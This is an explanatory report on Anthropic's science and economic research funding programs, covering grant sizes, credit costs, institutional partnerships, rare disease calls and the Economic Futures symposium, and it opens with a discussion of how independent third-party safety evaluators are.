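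An evaluation of a company's safety gives others much less to check. The evaluator reads internal documents, talks to staff and decides whether the company's case for its own safety is sound. Two careful people could reach different conclusions from the same material, and METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. If the company pays the evaluator, the money may affect the conclusion itself, and outsiders can't repeat the judgment to check. EconoTimes reported a related argument from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

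SecureBio has developed tests for Anthropic and also assesses the biological risks of Claude. If it uses its own tests in the assessment, any blind spot in them will carry over, however honest the assessors are. A second evaluator with different tests would be the obvious remedy.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough just because Anthropic doesn't pay its staff's salaries. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

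In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extends the complaint to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, many of which share donors and former colleagues with the industry. The forum has a written standard for conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the standard's employment rules overlook pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

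The worry about future access is the most serious of these because it applies even to an evaluator that takes no money. It is somewhat reassuring that METR openly questioned Anthropic's position on the AI research threshold in its November 2026 review. But the two agreed about the overall risk, so the arrangement has not yet been tested by a case in which METR thinks a model is too dangerous to release. With pooled or government funding, Accenture would not have to bill the company it judges, but Anthropic would still decide who gets access unless a law or binding agreement removed that choice.

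## AI for Science as launched in 2025

Anthropic launched AI for Science on May 5, 2025, to give scientists free use of Claude in their research. The 2024 call had paid people to find out what the company's models could do. Applicants to the new program could choose any scientific question that Claude could help answer, and the program provided API credits but no cash.

Anthropic wanted "high-impact" projects, particularly in biology and the life sciences. Its main interests were complex biological systems, genetic data, farm productivity and new drugs, especially drugs for the diseases that do the most damage worldwide. Scientists in other fields could also apply, and Anthropic (2026) described the supported work as ranging from drug repurposing to quantum simulation. When Anthropic widened the program in August 2026, however, it acknowledged that it had largely supported the biological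 sciences until then.

### What $20,000 in credits could buy

A successful applicant received up to $20,000 in credits to spend over six months, according to BusinessGhana's *Anthropic launches a program to support scientific research*, a reprint of TechCrunch's report on the launch. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* wrongly gave the limit as $20,000 per month. The University of British Columbia's notice to its researchers, *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025), gave the correct total but not the six-month period.

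When the program opened, Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens for text sent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model, and $15 per million for text the model wrote. (A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.) If a biologist wanted 500-token summaries of 10,000-token papers, each paper would cost 3 cents to read and three quarters of a cent to summarize, so $20,000 in credits would cover more than 500,000 papers.

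AI agents use up credits faster because an agent sends the model a growing record of its work at every step. At $10 per programming session, the full award would pay for 2,000 sessions, or about 11 a day for six months. Many laboratories would have trouble using that much, so the time limit probably mattered more to them than the dollar limit. A team that works with patient records, for example, may need an ethics committee's approval, which can take months. If the six months began with the award, the team could lose much of its credit while it waited.

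Grantees could use only publicly available models and got no exemption from the Usage Policy, Anthropic's rules for using Claude. These limits affected biologists more than researchers in fields such as astronomy. Seventeen days after the launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards, whose filters can block legitimate questions about viruses. In a later call for projects on rare diseases, Anthropic told applicants that work likely to trigger its biology filters might qualify for an exemption.

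### Who could apply

Applicants had to be adults and belong to a research institution, which ruled out independent scholars. The Australian National University, which later received credits, describes the program as open to academic and nonprofit institutions.

Anthropic excluded applicants from several countries, including China, Russia and Iran, The Decoder reported. Anthropic did not sell Claude in those three countries either, so the exclusion followed its existing policy on where people could use its models.

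### From application to decision

Researchers applied through a form on Anthropic's website. Anthropic's staff, including specialists in the relevant fields, reviewed the applications and chose recipients on the first Monday of each month. The program launched on the first Monday of May, so the next selection date was June 2. Monthly selection is fast for research funding. A grant from the US National Institutes of Health often takes most of a year, and by then Anthropic may have replaced the model the applicant planned to use.

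Anthropic said in its announcement that it would consider the researcher's contributions to science, the project's potential impact and how much AI could speed up the work. BusinessGhana listed Anthropic's criteria for the monthly selection as scientific merit, potential impact, technical feasibility and biosecurity screening. Only the announcement included the researcher's past contributions, a criterion that would tend to favor established scientists over a doctoral student with an equally good idea.

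A hypothetical team wants to use Claude to search old papers for forgotten drugs that might work against resistant tuberculosis. On scientific merit, a reviewer might ask how the team would tell a real lead from a coincidence in a small trial from 1962. Impact is easy to argue, since tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. Feasibility depends on whether Claude can reliably read poor scans of old papers and whether the team has the right to use paywalled ones.

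The biosecurity screening checked whether the research could help someone cause biological harm. A list of old drugs poses little danger, but if the same team also asked Claude to predict which mutations would make the bacterium resistant to a new drug, the answer could help a doctor choose a treatment or help someone else make a more dangerous strain. The screening had to identify that risk from a written proposal, before the team had used any credits. It could not detect later changes to the team's plans, although the Usage Policy and the filters still applied.

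Anthropic's official rules for the program leave the final decision to its "sole discretion". As with the 2024 call, Anthropic kept that decision rather than giving it to an outside panel. It published no weights for the criteria. The Decoder described the criteria as "objective", which can be fairly accurate for technical feasibility, but experts routinely disagree about merit and impact.

Anthropic did not reply individually to applicants it rejected. Answering everyone takes time, and a dishonest applicant who learned why a proposal failed the biosecurity screening could use that information to pass it. But honest applicants could not tell whether the science was weak, the plan was impractical or the topic had alarmed a reviewer, so they had little idea what to change before reapplying.

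Anthropic looked for projects that AI could "meaningfully accelerate", which makes sense for a program that offers only access to an AI model. The grantees are therefore scientists whom Anthropic expected Claude to help. Even if most of them report good results, outsiders can learn little from this about how useful Claude would be to the average laboratory.

### What grantees give in return

The official rules give Anthropic a license to use grantees in its publicity. Universities and charities often publicize the research they fund, and a young laboratory may welcome the attention. But Anthropic also sells the product its grantees use, so a story about a discovery made with Claude also advertises Claude. The company has much more reason to publicize successful projects than those in which Claude didn't help.

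Grantees must also take part in surveys and interviews, and Anthropic may publish aggregated findings from them. These could be valuable to other scientists, who would want to know if, for example, 60 out of 100 teams reported that Claude invented references. But grantees might give more favorable answers because Anthropic could give them more credits. Aggregation protects their privacy but prevents readers from checking an answer against the project it describes.

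Earlier versions of the rules stated how much credit a recipient could get. Anthropic removed the amount in the version dated August 25, 2026, and two days later announced awards of up to $50,000 per project. The company can now change the limit without revising the rules, so an applicant has to rely on the latest announcement.

Anthropic published a large study of scientists that autumn, *How scientists use Claude* (2026), but it can't show what AI for Science achieved. The study covers about 207,000 research sessions from consumer plans, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reported, whereas AI for Science credits pay for API use. Some grantees may have appeared in the data through personal subscriptions, or among the 528 researchers who answered an accompanying survey.

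Anthropic's analysis of 200,000 scientific research sessions gives some idea of what to expect from the grants. A summary on a Korean programming forum, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gives the main figures for August and September 2026. Data analysis accounted for 34% of research sessions in ordinary Claude and 48% in Claude Code, the version for programming. Writing made up 32% in ordinary Claude. The surveyed researchers thought generating ideas and collecting data mattered most, but they used Claude less for those. They hardly used it for the tasks AI was least able to do, including most physical work.

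Physical work limits how much API credits can speed up a biologist's research, however many credits they receive. If a project spends 30% of its time at the laboratory bench and Claude cuts the time for everything else to zero, the project finishes a little more than three times as fast. The study estimated much larger speedups for statistics and computer science, of up to 15 or 16 times, if AI automated every step that wasn't physical. It presented this as a scenario based on assumptions, not as a forecast.

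### Early doubts and three projects

TechCrunch was skeptical when the program began. It reported, in an article reprinted by BusinessGhana, that many researchers did not find AI especially useful for guiding research because it was unreliable, and that results from AI systems built for science had mostly been underwhelming. Google announced in 2023 that GNoME, one of its AI systems, had helped produce about 40 new materials, but an outside analysis found that none of them was new.

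Later results have undercut the general doubt about AI's usefulness to science. By August 2026, Anthropic could point to progress on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, and to Claude's work on protein design. But the company described these as examples of ambitious research that uses a great deal of computing power, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary laboratory can do with $20,000 in credits. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and institutions* (2026) reports support for "hundreds of projects". Every hundred projects that received the original $20,000 maximum would have received credits with a total face value of $2 million.

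#### Every Cure: new uses for old drugs

Every Cure looks for diseases that existing drugs could treat. An approved drug has already passed safety tests, so a new use for it can reach patients sooner than a new drug could. But if the patent has expired, there may be no company willing to pay for the trial. David Fajgenbaum, one of Every Cure's founders, nearly died of Castleman disease, a rare disorder that shut down his organs while he was a medical student. He went through seven chemotherapies before he helped find an existing drug that worked.

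Google Cloud's *Every Cure* describes the group as matching 4,000 drugs against 18,000 diseases, which gives 72 million pairs. That is too many to test, so software has to predict which pairs are promising, and people examine the best candidates.

According to Anthropic, Every Cure uses Claude to identify opportunities "across millions of candidates". Claude probably doesn't study each candidate closely. If the group received the 2025 maximum and spread it over all 72 million pairs, it would have about three hundredths of a cent per pair, and having Claude read a single paper would cost a hundred times that at the 2025 price. It would make more sense to have cheaper software pick 10,000 promising pairs first. The group could then spend $2 on each, enough for Claude to read and summarize about 50 papers and note which ones contradict the prediction.

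Every Cure has reported progress, but it is unclear how much is due to Claude. Google Cloud credits Google's AI with cutting the time for a full round of predictions from 100 days to about 17 hours, and lists nine repurposing programs that Every Cure started in one year. Like Anthropic, Google has a reason to describe the work in a way that favors its own product. Anthropic gave no result for its part of the work, such as a drug that Claude found and the other software missed.

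#### The Centre for Population Genomics: sorting genetic variants

The Centre for Population Genomics is a joint initiative of two Australian medical research institutes, the Garvan Institute and the Murdoch Children's Research Institute. It is building a system in which Claude helps diagnose children with rare genetic conditions. Its credits are part of an AUD$3 million deal Anthropic made with four Australian institutions in 2026, so they probably did not come through the monthly competition.

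Everyone's DNA differs from the standard reference sequence in millions of places, and almost all of these variants are harmless. To diagnose a child, a laboratory first uses a computer to remove variants that are common in healthy people or unlikely to affect a gene. Specialists then check whether the parents carry each remaining variant, whether other patients with the same symptoms have it, and whether anyone has tested its effect in cells. Finally, they place it in one of five categories, from benign to pathogenic, with "uncertain significance" in the middle.

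The specialists' genetic analysis is slow because the evidence for one variant may be scattered across several databases and a dozen papers. Anthropic calls this step the main bottleneck in diagnosing these children. In the planned system, Claude drafts the classification and an expert reviews it.

The expert's review is an important safeguard because a wrong classification could lead a family to stop looking for the real cause. The review works only if the expert checks the evidence, and if 19 out of 20 drafts are right, a busy reviewer may approve the wrong one without checking. A convincing test would have experts classify several hundred variants without seeing Claude's drafts, then compare the two sets of answers and the time each took. Anthropic has described the system's purpose but has given no figures for its accuracy or speed.

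#### The Australian National University: software for rare diseases

At ANU, Associate Professor Dan Andrews leads a team that analyzes genetic sequencing data from people with rare diseases. Diagnosis currently depends on individual specialists with decades of experience, and the team wants to put their knowledge into AI tools so that patients don't have to rely on one person being available (ANU, 2026).

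The team uses Claude to help analyze the sequencing data and Claude Code to write specialized software. The software may prove more dependable, because it can apply the same rule to every patient, whereas a language model can give different answers to the same question on different days. Another laboratory can also read and test the code. Someone still has to turn the specialist's judgment into a rule, which is difficult when the specialist can't fully explain it.

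Andrews says his team now builds tools so quickly that it has begun to think about much larger problems. He predicts that the benefit to patients "will be transformative", with more of them receiving a diagnosis. The project was just starting, and the university's announcement included no results, such as how many patients the team had diagnosed or how often the tools agreed with a specialist.

ANU also received credits for teaching. ANU School of Computing's *ANU Partners with AI Safety Company Anthropic to Strengthen its AI Research* describes a donation of AUD$500,000 that lets computing students use Claude in their courses, including a large first-year class, regardless of their finances. At the exchange rate in Anthropic's Australian announcement, that is about US$347,000, or 17 times the 2025 limit for a single project. ANU did not say how much Andrews's team received.

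## AI for Science in 2026: larger awards and institutional partners

In 2026 Anthropic raised the maximum AI for Science award from $20,000 to $50,000 per project, opened some of the credits to startups, and brought in universities and foundations as partners. In October it also promised $150 million to the US government's science program.

### The February partnerships

Anthropic began with two partnerships on February 2, naming the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) its founding partners in the life sciences (Anthropic, 2026). The Allen Institute is a nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2003 to do biological research, and HHMI is one of the largest private funders of biomedical research in the United States. Its announcement gave no dollar figure for either partnership and did not mention AI for Science, whose applicants had to compete for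 credits each month.

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* that the company chose these two because other laboratories already depend on what they produce. The Allen Institute publishes maps of the mouse brain that show where genes are active, and scientists at HHMI's Janelia Research Campus developed GCaMP, a sensor that lets researchers watch neurons fire. Jonah Cool, Anthropic's head of life sciences partnerships, argued that faster work at such places helps science as a whole.

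At Janelia, the partners plan to build laboratory AI agents connected to instruments and data-processing software. A biologist with ideas for 100 experiments and money for 10 could ask an agent which 10 to run. Cool described this as the starting point and expects models to help form hypotheses later.

The Allen Institute's project would coordinate several specialized agents. One might combine different kinds of measurements, another might track how genes and diseases are related, and a third might design the next experiment. The institute says agents will also classify brain cells by function, shape and other properties. Anthropic thinks such systems could reduce months of manual analysis to hours. But the institute's influence makes mistakes more harmful, because if an agent mislabels a cell type in a widely used map, the error affects every laboratory that relies on it.

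Anthropic said openly that it expected the work with the Allen Institute to reveal "usability gaps and failure modes" that don't appear in more controlled settings, and both partnerships to inform the development of Claude's abilities in the life sciences. These partners would help improve Claude, while the 2025 grantees gave Anthropic publicity and answers to its surveys.

### Claude Science and its call for projects

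On June 30, Anthropic released Claude Science, an app for researchers who would otherwise switch among literature databases, programming notebooks and computer clusters, each with its own file formats. The user works with one coordinating agent, which has more than 60 ready-made skills and connections to outside tools, including tools for genomics. The app runs on a scientist's own computer or on a remote machine. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) emphasizes that every output carries a history of the steps that produced it, so that other people can check and reproduce the result.

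Anthropic issued a call for projects along with the product, reportedly for up to 50 projects at up to $30,000 each, or $1.5 million at most. Launching them together gave the company early users whose difficulties could guide the next version. The scientists got a tool that requires less programming than the API, which mattered for biologists who had never written software to use their credits.

### The rare disease grants

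On July 20, Anthropic opened a call for research on rare genetic diseases. It offered up to $50,000 in credits over six months, two and a half times the 2025 limit for the same length of time. Applicants had until August 2. Two weeks is enough time for a team with a project ready but very little for a volunteer-run patient organization.

This was the first of several planned calls on a single theme. Anthropic explained that projects had been "more generative" when several grantees worked on related questions and exchanged tips. It gave no figures to support this, but the idea is plausible. Teams struggling to get Claude to read the same kind of patient registry can share a solution, while a geneticist has less to learn from someone simulating quantum systems. Reviewers can also compare similar proposals more easily. But themed calls give Anthropic more influence over what scientists study,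 since a researcher with a better idea about malaria must use the general program or wait for a suitable theme.

Anthropic estimated that 400 million people live with one of more than 7,000 rare diseases. It acknowledged that other counts reach 10,000 and that "rare disease" has no agreed definition. Because patients are so scattered, doctors have trouble building registries and designing trials. Specialists also tend to study each disease in isolation and can miss that two diseases damage the same process in the body.

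#### Basic science with the Monarch Initiative

The first track was for scientists doing basic research, and Anthropic hoped it would bring together clinical researchers, patient organizations and data scientists. The track's partner was the Monarch Initiative, an international consortium that builds shared resources for the study of rare diseases. One of these, the Mondo Disease Ontology, matches disease definitions across medical databases, which may list the same disease under different names and codes. Without this matching, a computer that combines the databases will count one disease as several. Monarch also has a "knowledge graph" that links genes to their physical effects across species, so a mutation in a mouse can offer clues about a similar one in a child.

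Monarch's contributors have recently been building DisMech, a library describing how diseases work that AI agents can read easily. Suppose one disease causes blindness and another causes kidney failure, and the genes behind both affect cilia, the tiny hairlike structures on cells. A grantee could have Claude read case reports and genetic databases for the two diseases, propose a link, rank it against other candidates and attach the evidence. An expert would decide whether the link was real. If it was, a drug in development for one disease might be worth testing on the other.

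Anthropic suggested two other kinds of project for this track. One was to organize patient groups' data for natural history studies, which record how a disease develops over time. Drug developers need these studies because a trial with very few patients may have no untreated group for comparison. The other was to test how well AI models match symptoms to diseases or predict the effect of an unexplained genetic variant, including "an honest accounting of where they fail". Such tests would resemble the evaluations Anthropic sought in 2024 and could produce results unflattering to Claude.

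The results of the first track must be public on Monarch's website, so scientists without credits can build on them, including those who use another company's model. Anthropic did not define "outputs" in the call, so it is unclear whether grantees must also publish predictions that turned out wrong. Publishing those would save other teams from repeating them. Publication can also threaten privacy. If a disease has only 30 known patients, a summary with a child's age, country and symptoms may identify the child even without a name.

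#### Drug development at startups

The second track was for biotechnologists and young biotech companies. This departed from the standing AI for Science program, which Anthropic describes as being for academic and nonprofit researchers. The companies would get credits and access to Claude Science.

Anthropic wrote that getting from a confirmed genetic diagnosis to an available treatment takes one to two years. That range can only apply to treatments designed for the mutations of one or a few patients, since a conventional new drug usually takes a decade or more. Much of the time goes to waiting for a certified manufacturing slot, running safety studies one after another, and assembling thousands of pages of documents. Claude can help most with the documents. If the documents take four months of an 18-month process and Claude reduces that to one month, the patient still waits 15 months.

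Combining patients in one trial could save more time. A developer may need to file a separate application with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving each patient an individual therapy. If Claude helped show that several therapies work in the same way, regulators might accept a single "basket trial" covering them all.

In one of Anthropic's example projects, a company would use Claude to justify the first dose of a treatment made for a single patient. The company can't test a range of doses on other patients, so it has to reason from animal experiments and similar drugs. A common way to convert an animal's dose per kilogram to a person's is to divide the animal's weight by the person's, raise the result to the power of 0.33, and multiply the dose by that number. If a 20-gram mouse tolerates 10 milligrams per kilogram and the patient is a 20-kilogram child, the weight ratio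 is 0.001 and the multiplier is about 0.1. The equivalent dose is about 1 milligram per kilogram, and doctors would normally start below it.

The arithmetic is easy, but it is much harder to decide whether the rule applies to a new genetic therapy and which earlier therapies are similar enough to serve as precedents. Claude could find candidates quickly, but a specialist would have to check them because a poor choice could injure the child.

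Other projects might look for early signs that a drug is working, or draft and cross-check regulatory documents. The Violet Research Institute, an existing partner, already used Claude to navigate FDA guidelines, analyze experimental data and draft filings. The institute is a small nonprofit that studies disorders affecting fewer than one in 50,000 births.

Anthropic did not apply the public-output rule to the second track. A startup may have to keep its results private until it has filed for a patent, and its investors may insist on secrecy. But it would help the next company treating a related mutation to know how the first one chose its dose, or which early sign of success turned out to be useless. Anthropic could have required publication after a year or two, which would have protected the companies and still shared the knowledge.

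Anthropic wrote in the call that Claude can't help where data are too scarce or too badly organized, and that it may do little for patients whose insurer won't authorize a test or who have no access to a diagnostic clinic.

### Free seats and more fields

On August 27 Anthropic also offered scientists 10,000 seats on a Claude team plan for one year and said it intended to extend the offer well beyond that number. Standard seats were free, and *Claude Team plan for scientists* lists their regular price as $20 a month. Premium seats, with five times the usage limit, cost $15 a month. If scientists took all 10,000 as standard seats, a year's use would be worth $2.4 million at the regular price.

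The head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution had to register first. According to a notice from the University of Rhode Island, they could then add up to 25 lab members, including students and outside collaborators. The notice also cited Anthropic's statement that it would not train its models on data from the offer, an assurance that is important to scientists with unpublished results.

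Anthropic invited laboratories that outgrew their seats to apply for API credits. At the same time, it extended the $50,000 maximum to projects on any scientific subject and opened applications to any researcher, particularly those in fields outside biology. This changed the program's emphasis more than its scope, since Anthropic had already listed physics and chemistry among the supported fields in March. By late October, it could also cite projects in climate science and mathematics.

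### Why biologists get weaker models

Biologists had received most of the program's support, but in the August expansion Anthropic limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus-class models, which are weaker than those mathematicians could use. Anthropic's more capable models come in two forms: Fable, which is on general sale, and Mythos, which is restricted. Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development because the answers could have dual uses.

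Gene therapies often use a disabled virus to carry DNA, so their designers may ask the same question about how a virus enters human cells as someone trying to make a disease more infectious. A filter that checks only the question can't reliably tell them apart. Blocking the whole subject is safer, but it stops much harmless research, probably including most of what the rare disease grantees want to do.

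Anthropic instead checks who is asking. It has been working with the US government on a program that gives life sciences professionals access to Mythos-class models, and the first participants had enrolled by late August. Access has since widened. Anthropic released new versions of both models on November 9, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* explained that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards and that biomedical research organizations could apply for Mythos.

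An AI for Science award does not include that access, because the program's standing rules exclude non-public models. A grantee who needs Mythos has to get separate approval, which is probably easier for a famous institute than for a startup with three employees. But the restriction may matter little to many grantees. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge work, and writing analysis software or summarizing case reports seldom requires the company's strongest model.

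### Partners that choose the recipients

*AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (Anthropic, October 28, 2026) lists 20 partners, divided into science funders and societies, institutions, and research projects and initiatives. All were part of an expansion of the credits program, but credits can reach scientists by different routes. A foundation could offer them to people it already funds, along with cash for salaries and equipment, while a research project could use them itself. A foundation that knows a field well may also judge proposals better than Anthropic's staff.

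The University of Toronto is one partner that chooses the recipients itself. Its Data Sciences Institute leads an initiative to distribute $1 million in Claude credits (*DSI to lead initiative awarding $1M in Anthropic Claude AI credits*). Under the rules in *Claude API Credit Award*, the institute makes awards of up to $100,000 that last up to 12 months. That maximum is twice what Anthropic offers a project directly, and the $1 million is enough for ten awards of the maximum size. Applicants from the university and its external funding partners had more than two months to apply.

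The institute adds no conditions to Anthropic's terms, and the credits go straight into the winners' Claude accounts. The university chooses which projects to support, but the credits can be used only for Claude.

The university quoted Brian Peters, Anthropic's head of government affairs for North America, on why the company supported it. Peters praised Toronto for continuing neural network research when most of the field had moved on. A government affairs executive is an unusual choice to speak about a science grant, so Anthropic may also have hoped the partnership would improve its standing with Canadian policymakers.

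Partner institutions do not always run a competition. When ANU announced its partnership in April, Dan Andrews's team was already using Claude.

### The Genesis Mission

Anthropic made its largest commitment to science in the United States through the federal government. President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up research with AI, and the Department of Energy leads it. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

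In December 2025, Anthropic and the U.S. Department of Energy announced a multi-year partnership on energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity. The partnership could affect work at all 17 national laboratories. On October 8, 2026, Anthropic committed $150 million over three years.

The commitment's value to scientists depends on how much of it is credits and how much is cash, training or engineers' time. The summary in Anthropic's *Partnerships* gives only the total. Other companies' pledges to the mission are also mixed. In July the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) counted more than $800 million in support from its partners, including computing credits, access to models, scientific expertise and direct funding.

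Credits are also worth less to a buyer who wouldn't have paid the list price. On October 27 Anthropic announced a 40% discount for government partners on its API and two of its subscription products. If the whole $150 million were API credits at list prices, an agency with that discount could have bought the same use for $90 million. Training is harder to value because it has no obvious price. A good engineer who spends a month at a national laboratory might help its scientists more than a large balance of unused credits.

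The mission has some protection against dependence on one supplier. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) reported that 24 organizations, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, had signed agreements with the department, and that anything they produced for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic". Software that works with different systems is easier to move from one company's technology to another's, but scientists who have spent three years learning to work with Claude may prefer to keep it when the free credits run out.

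### Neglected patients and future customers

Anthropic described the rare disease grants as part of its effort to bring AI's benefits to areas where they "might not emerge naturally through market forces". It gave a similar reason for its joint commitment with the Gates Foundation to provide $200 million over four years in grants, credits and technical support for global health, education and other causes. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026) instead grouped the rare disease grants with Claude Science and Anthropic's new internal drug discovery program, and called the combination a "broad, rapid push into the health-care market".

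Both accounts are partly right. Drug companies neglect many rare diseases because a treatment with 200 possible patients is unlikely to earn back its cost. Credits can make some of the research cheaper, but they don't increase the number of patients. An award of $50,000 is tiny compared with the cost of a clinical trial, but it could substantially help a patient organization that has ten years of disorganized records. The work with Monarch fits Anthropic's explanation best, because the results are public and useful even to someone who never pays for Claude.

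The commercial explanation fits the free seats better. University laboratories were already a promising market. Grace Huynh, who leads AI applications at the Allen Institute, told Goldman that many of its researchers were already using AI tools, especially Claude Code. Anthropic advertises the seats as available "at no cost to start", and wrote in August that it wanted to help scientists "access and increase their usage of Claude". If a laboratory head and 25 colleagues keep standard seats after the free year, they will pay $520 a month at the regular price, or $6,240 a year. Software companies often sell to universities this way, and nobody has to renew. The offer is also open worldwide, so it could help a laboratory that can't afford even $20 a month.

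Google's charitable arm, Google.org, made larger awards to fewer recipients than Anthropic did. It awarded $36 million to 17 organizations that use AI on climate and health problems (Johnson, 2026, *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs*). The average award was about $2.1 million, more than 40 times Anthropic's maximum for a single project.

The first rare disease credits should run out in early 2027, and Anthropic's renewal decisions will be better evidence of its priorities than its announcements. A company that mainly wanted customers would be most generous to startups and large institutes that might later pay, while one that mainly wanted to help neglected patients would also renew awards to small nonprofits that will never become paying customers.

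## The small Economic Futures grants of 2025

Anthropic launched the Economic Futures Program on June 27, 2025, during a public argument about AI and jobs. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had recently predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the forecast had upset the Trump administration. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said the week of the launch that his company had "seen no evidence of this". Neither claim could settle the question, because Lightcap was relying on what OpenAI saw among its business customers and Amodei was predicting the future.

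Under the program, Anthropic would pay for research on AI's economic effects, hold symposia on policy proposals, and expand the Anthropic Economic Index, its dataset on how people use Claude. Anthropic expected better data to allow better research, which would inform policy. The new data came first, on September 15, when *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory, et al., 2025) described how unevenly AI use had spread across places and businesses.

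### Terms of the awards

Each research award consisted of $10,000 to $50,000 in cash, $5,000 in API credits and advice on analyzing the Index data. Recipients could spend the cash on direct research costs, such as data access or research assistants' pay. In return, Anthropic asked them to present and share their findings within six months of receiving the money. It accepted applications on a rolling basis and planned to make the first awards in mid-August.

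Anthropic encouraged people with strong quantitative training to apply, including academic economists, data scientists and PhD students. It called the program multidisciplinary, and its terms allowed "novel data collection", which could include interviews. But the time limit would have made it hard for a sociologist to do a year-long interview study.

An in-house team at Anthropic planned to make 20 to 50 awards worldwide, according to Albergotti. The minimum, 20 awards of $10,000, would have cost $200,000 in cash plus $100,000 in credits at face value, and the maximum, 50 awards of $50,000, would have cost $2.5 million in cash plus $250,000 in credits. OpenAI had started a larger academic program, NextGenAI, four months earlier. SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic initiative will fund research into the economic impact of AI* (2025) noted that it offered $50 million in funding, computing and credits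 and had 15 partner institutions. That is an average of $3.3 million per institution, more than the maximum cost of Anthropic's entire plan, although OpenAI's money was for research in many fields.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic committed $10 million to expanding the program, according to its *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025). The full amount would have paid for about 180 awards of the maximum size, but it also had to cover more symposia.

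Economists probably needed the cash more than the credits. For example, an economist might have wanted Claude to read job advertisements and record whether each mentioned AI skills. At the mid-2025 price of Anthropic's Sonnet models, a 500-token advertisement and a 50-token answer would cost less than a quarter of a cent, so $5,000 would cover about 2.2 million advertisements. Few six-month projects would need more, but a license for the advertisements could use up much of a small grant.

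Anthropic also invited independent research institutions to propose partnerships and offered them API credits and other resources. It described a similar arrangement with the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute as an extension of the Index. Anthropic promised the institute's economists access to its business version of Claude, training sessions and online workshops, but mentioned no cash.

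### What economists could study

Anthropic suggested 12 topics, five on AI's effects and seven on possible responses, and said it would consider others. On AI's effects, it asked how quickly AI was creating jobs compared with how quickly it was displacing workers, and which workers moved successfully into new occupations. It also asked which human skills would stay valuable and why AI's abilities might not show up immediately in productivity statistics.

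The policy topics included how to tax an economy that relies more on capital and less on labor, and how to keep state governments solvent during that change. Anthropic also asked what mix of retraining, income support and job matching would help displaced workers most, and how AI might affect developing countries.

Some of the questions took AI's benefits for granted. Anthropic asked which early adopters were "seeing dramatic productivity gains" and what others could learn from them. An economist who studied only those companies could easily draw the wrong lesson, because companies that gained nothing might have used AI in the same way.

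The six-month limit also affected what economists could find out. For example, an economist might want to know whether companies have already cut back on hiring beginners, as Amodei's forecast would suggest. She could buy payroll records for workers aged 22 to 25 and use the Index to sort their jobs by how often people use Claude for the tasks involved. She might find that over two years, employment fell by 6% in the most exposed jobs and grew by 2% in the least exposed.

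The gap of 8 percentage points measures AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, and they might not have. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which could produce a similar gap without any AI. One check is to look at older workers in the same jobs. If their employment also fell by 6%, the records would contain no evidence that AI was hurting beginners in particular.

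This study can be done in six months because the payroll records already exist. Following newly laid-off workers until they settle into other occupations, or giving AI to randomly chosen companies and tracking whom they hire, would answer several of Anthropic's questions more convincingly, but would take longer than six months.

Albergotti asked Sarah Heck, then Anthropic's head of policy programs and partnerships, how existing statistics could show the effects of future AI tools. Heck said people already used AI widely enough for its effects to appear in data from sources such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics and LinkedIn. She added that researchers could work out how to measure AI's impact before the larger effects arrived. The second answer is stronger because researchers cannot go back and survey workers as they were in 2025.

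Heck hoped to fund people with diverse ideological backgrounds and wanted the program to be "politically agnostic" as far as possible. Albergotti thought paying for research would do more to prepare society than Amodei's predictions had, but did not expect clear-cut answers.

### The Georgetown symposium

For the symposia, Anthropic wanted briefs of two or three pages, each proposing a specific policy that a government or organization could adopt within 18 months. It offered the chosen authors travel, accommodation and an honorarium. The deadline for the first event was July 25, four weeks after the launch, so think tanks and academics who already had a proposal were at an advantage.

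Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy hosted that half-day event in Washington in September 2025. The school's *McCourt and Anthropic explore the promise and uncertainty posed by AI’s impacts* describes the program. Amodei opened the event by calling for urgent thought about how to share the wealth that AI creates. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed jobs, energy and geopolitics with the economist Tyler Cowen, a member of the company's Economic Advisory Council. Andreas Kern, who teaches at the school, explained how AI could help central banks detect trouble in their banking systems early.

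Anthropic published a list of awardees who gave short talks and others who didn't appear on stage. According to Anthropic's *Economic Futures Symposium proposals*, many of their ideas informed the nine categories of policy the company described in October. Anthropic sorted the categories by how much disruption AI might cause and said they did not necessarily represent its own positions.

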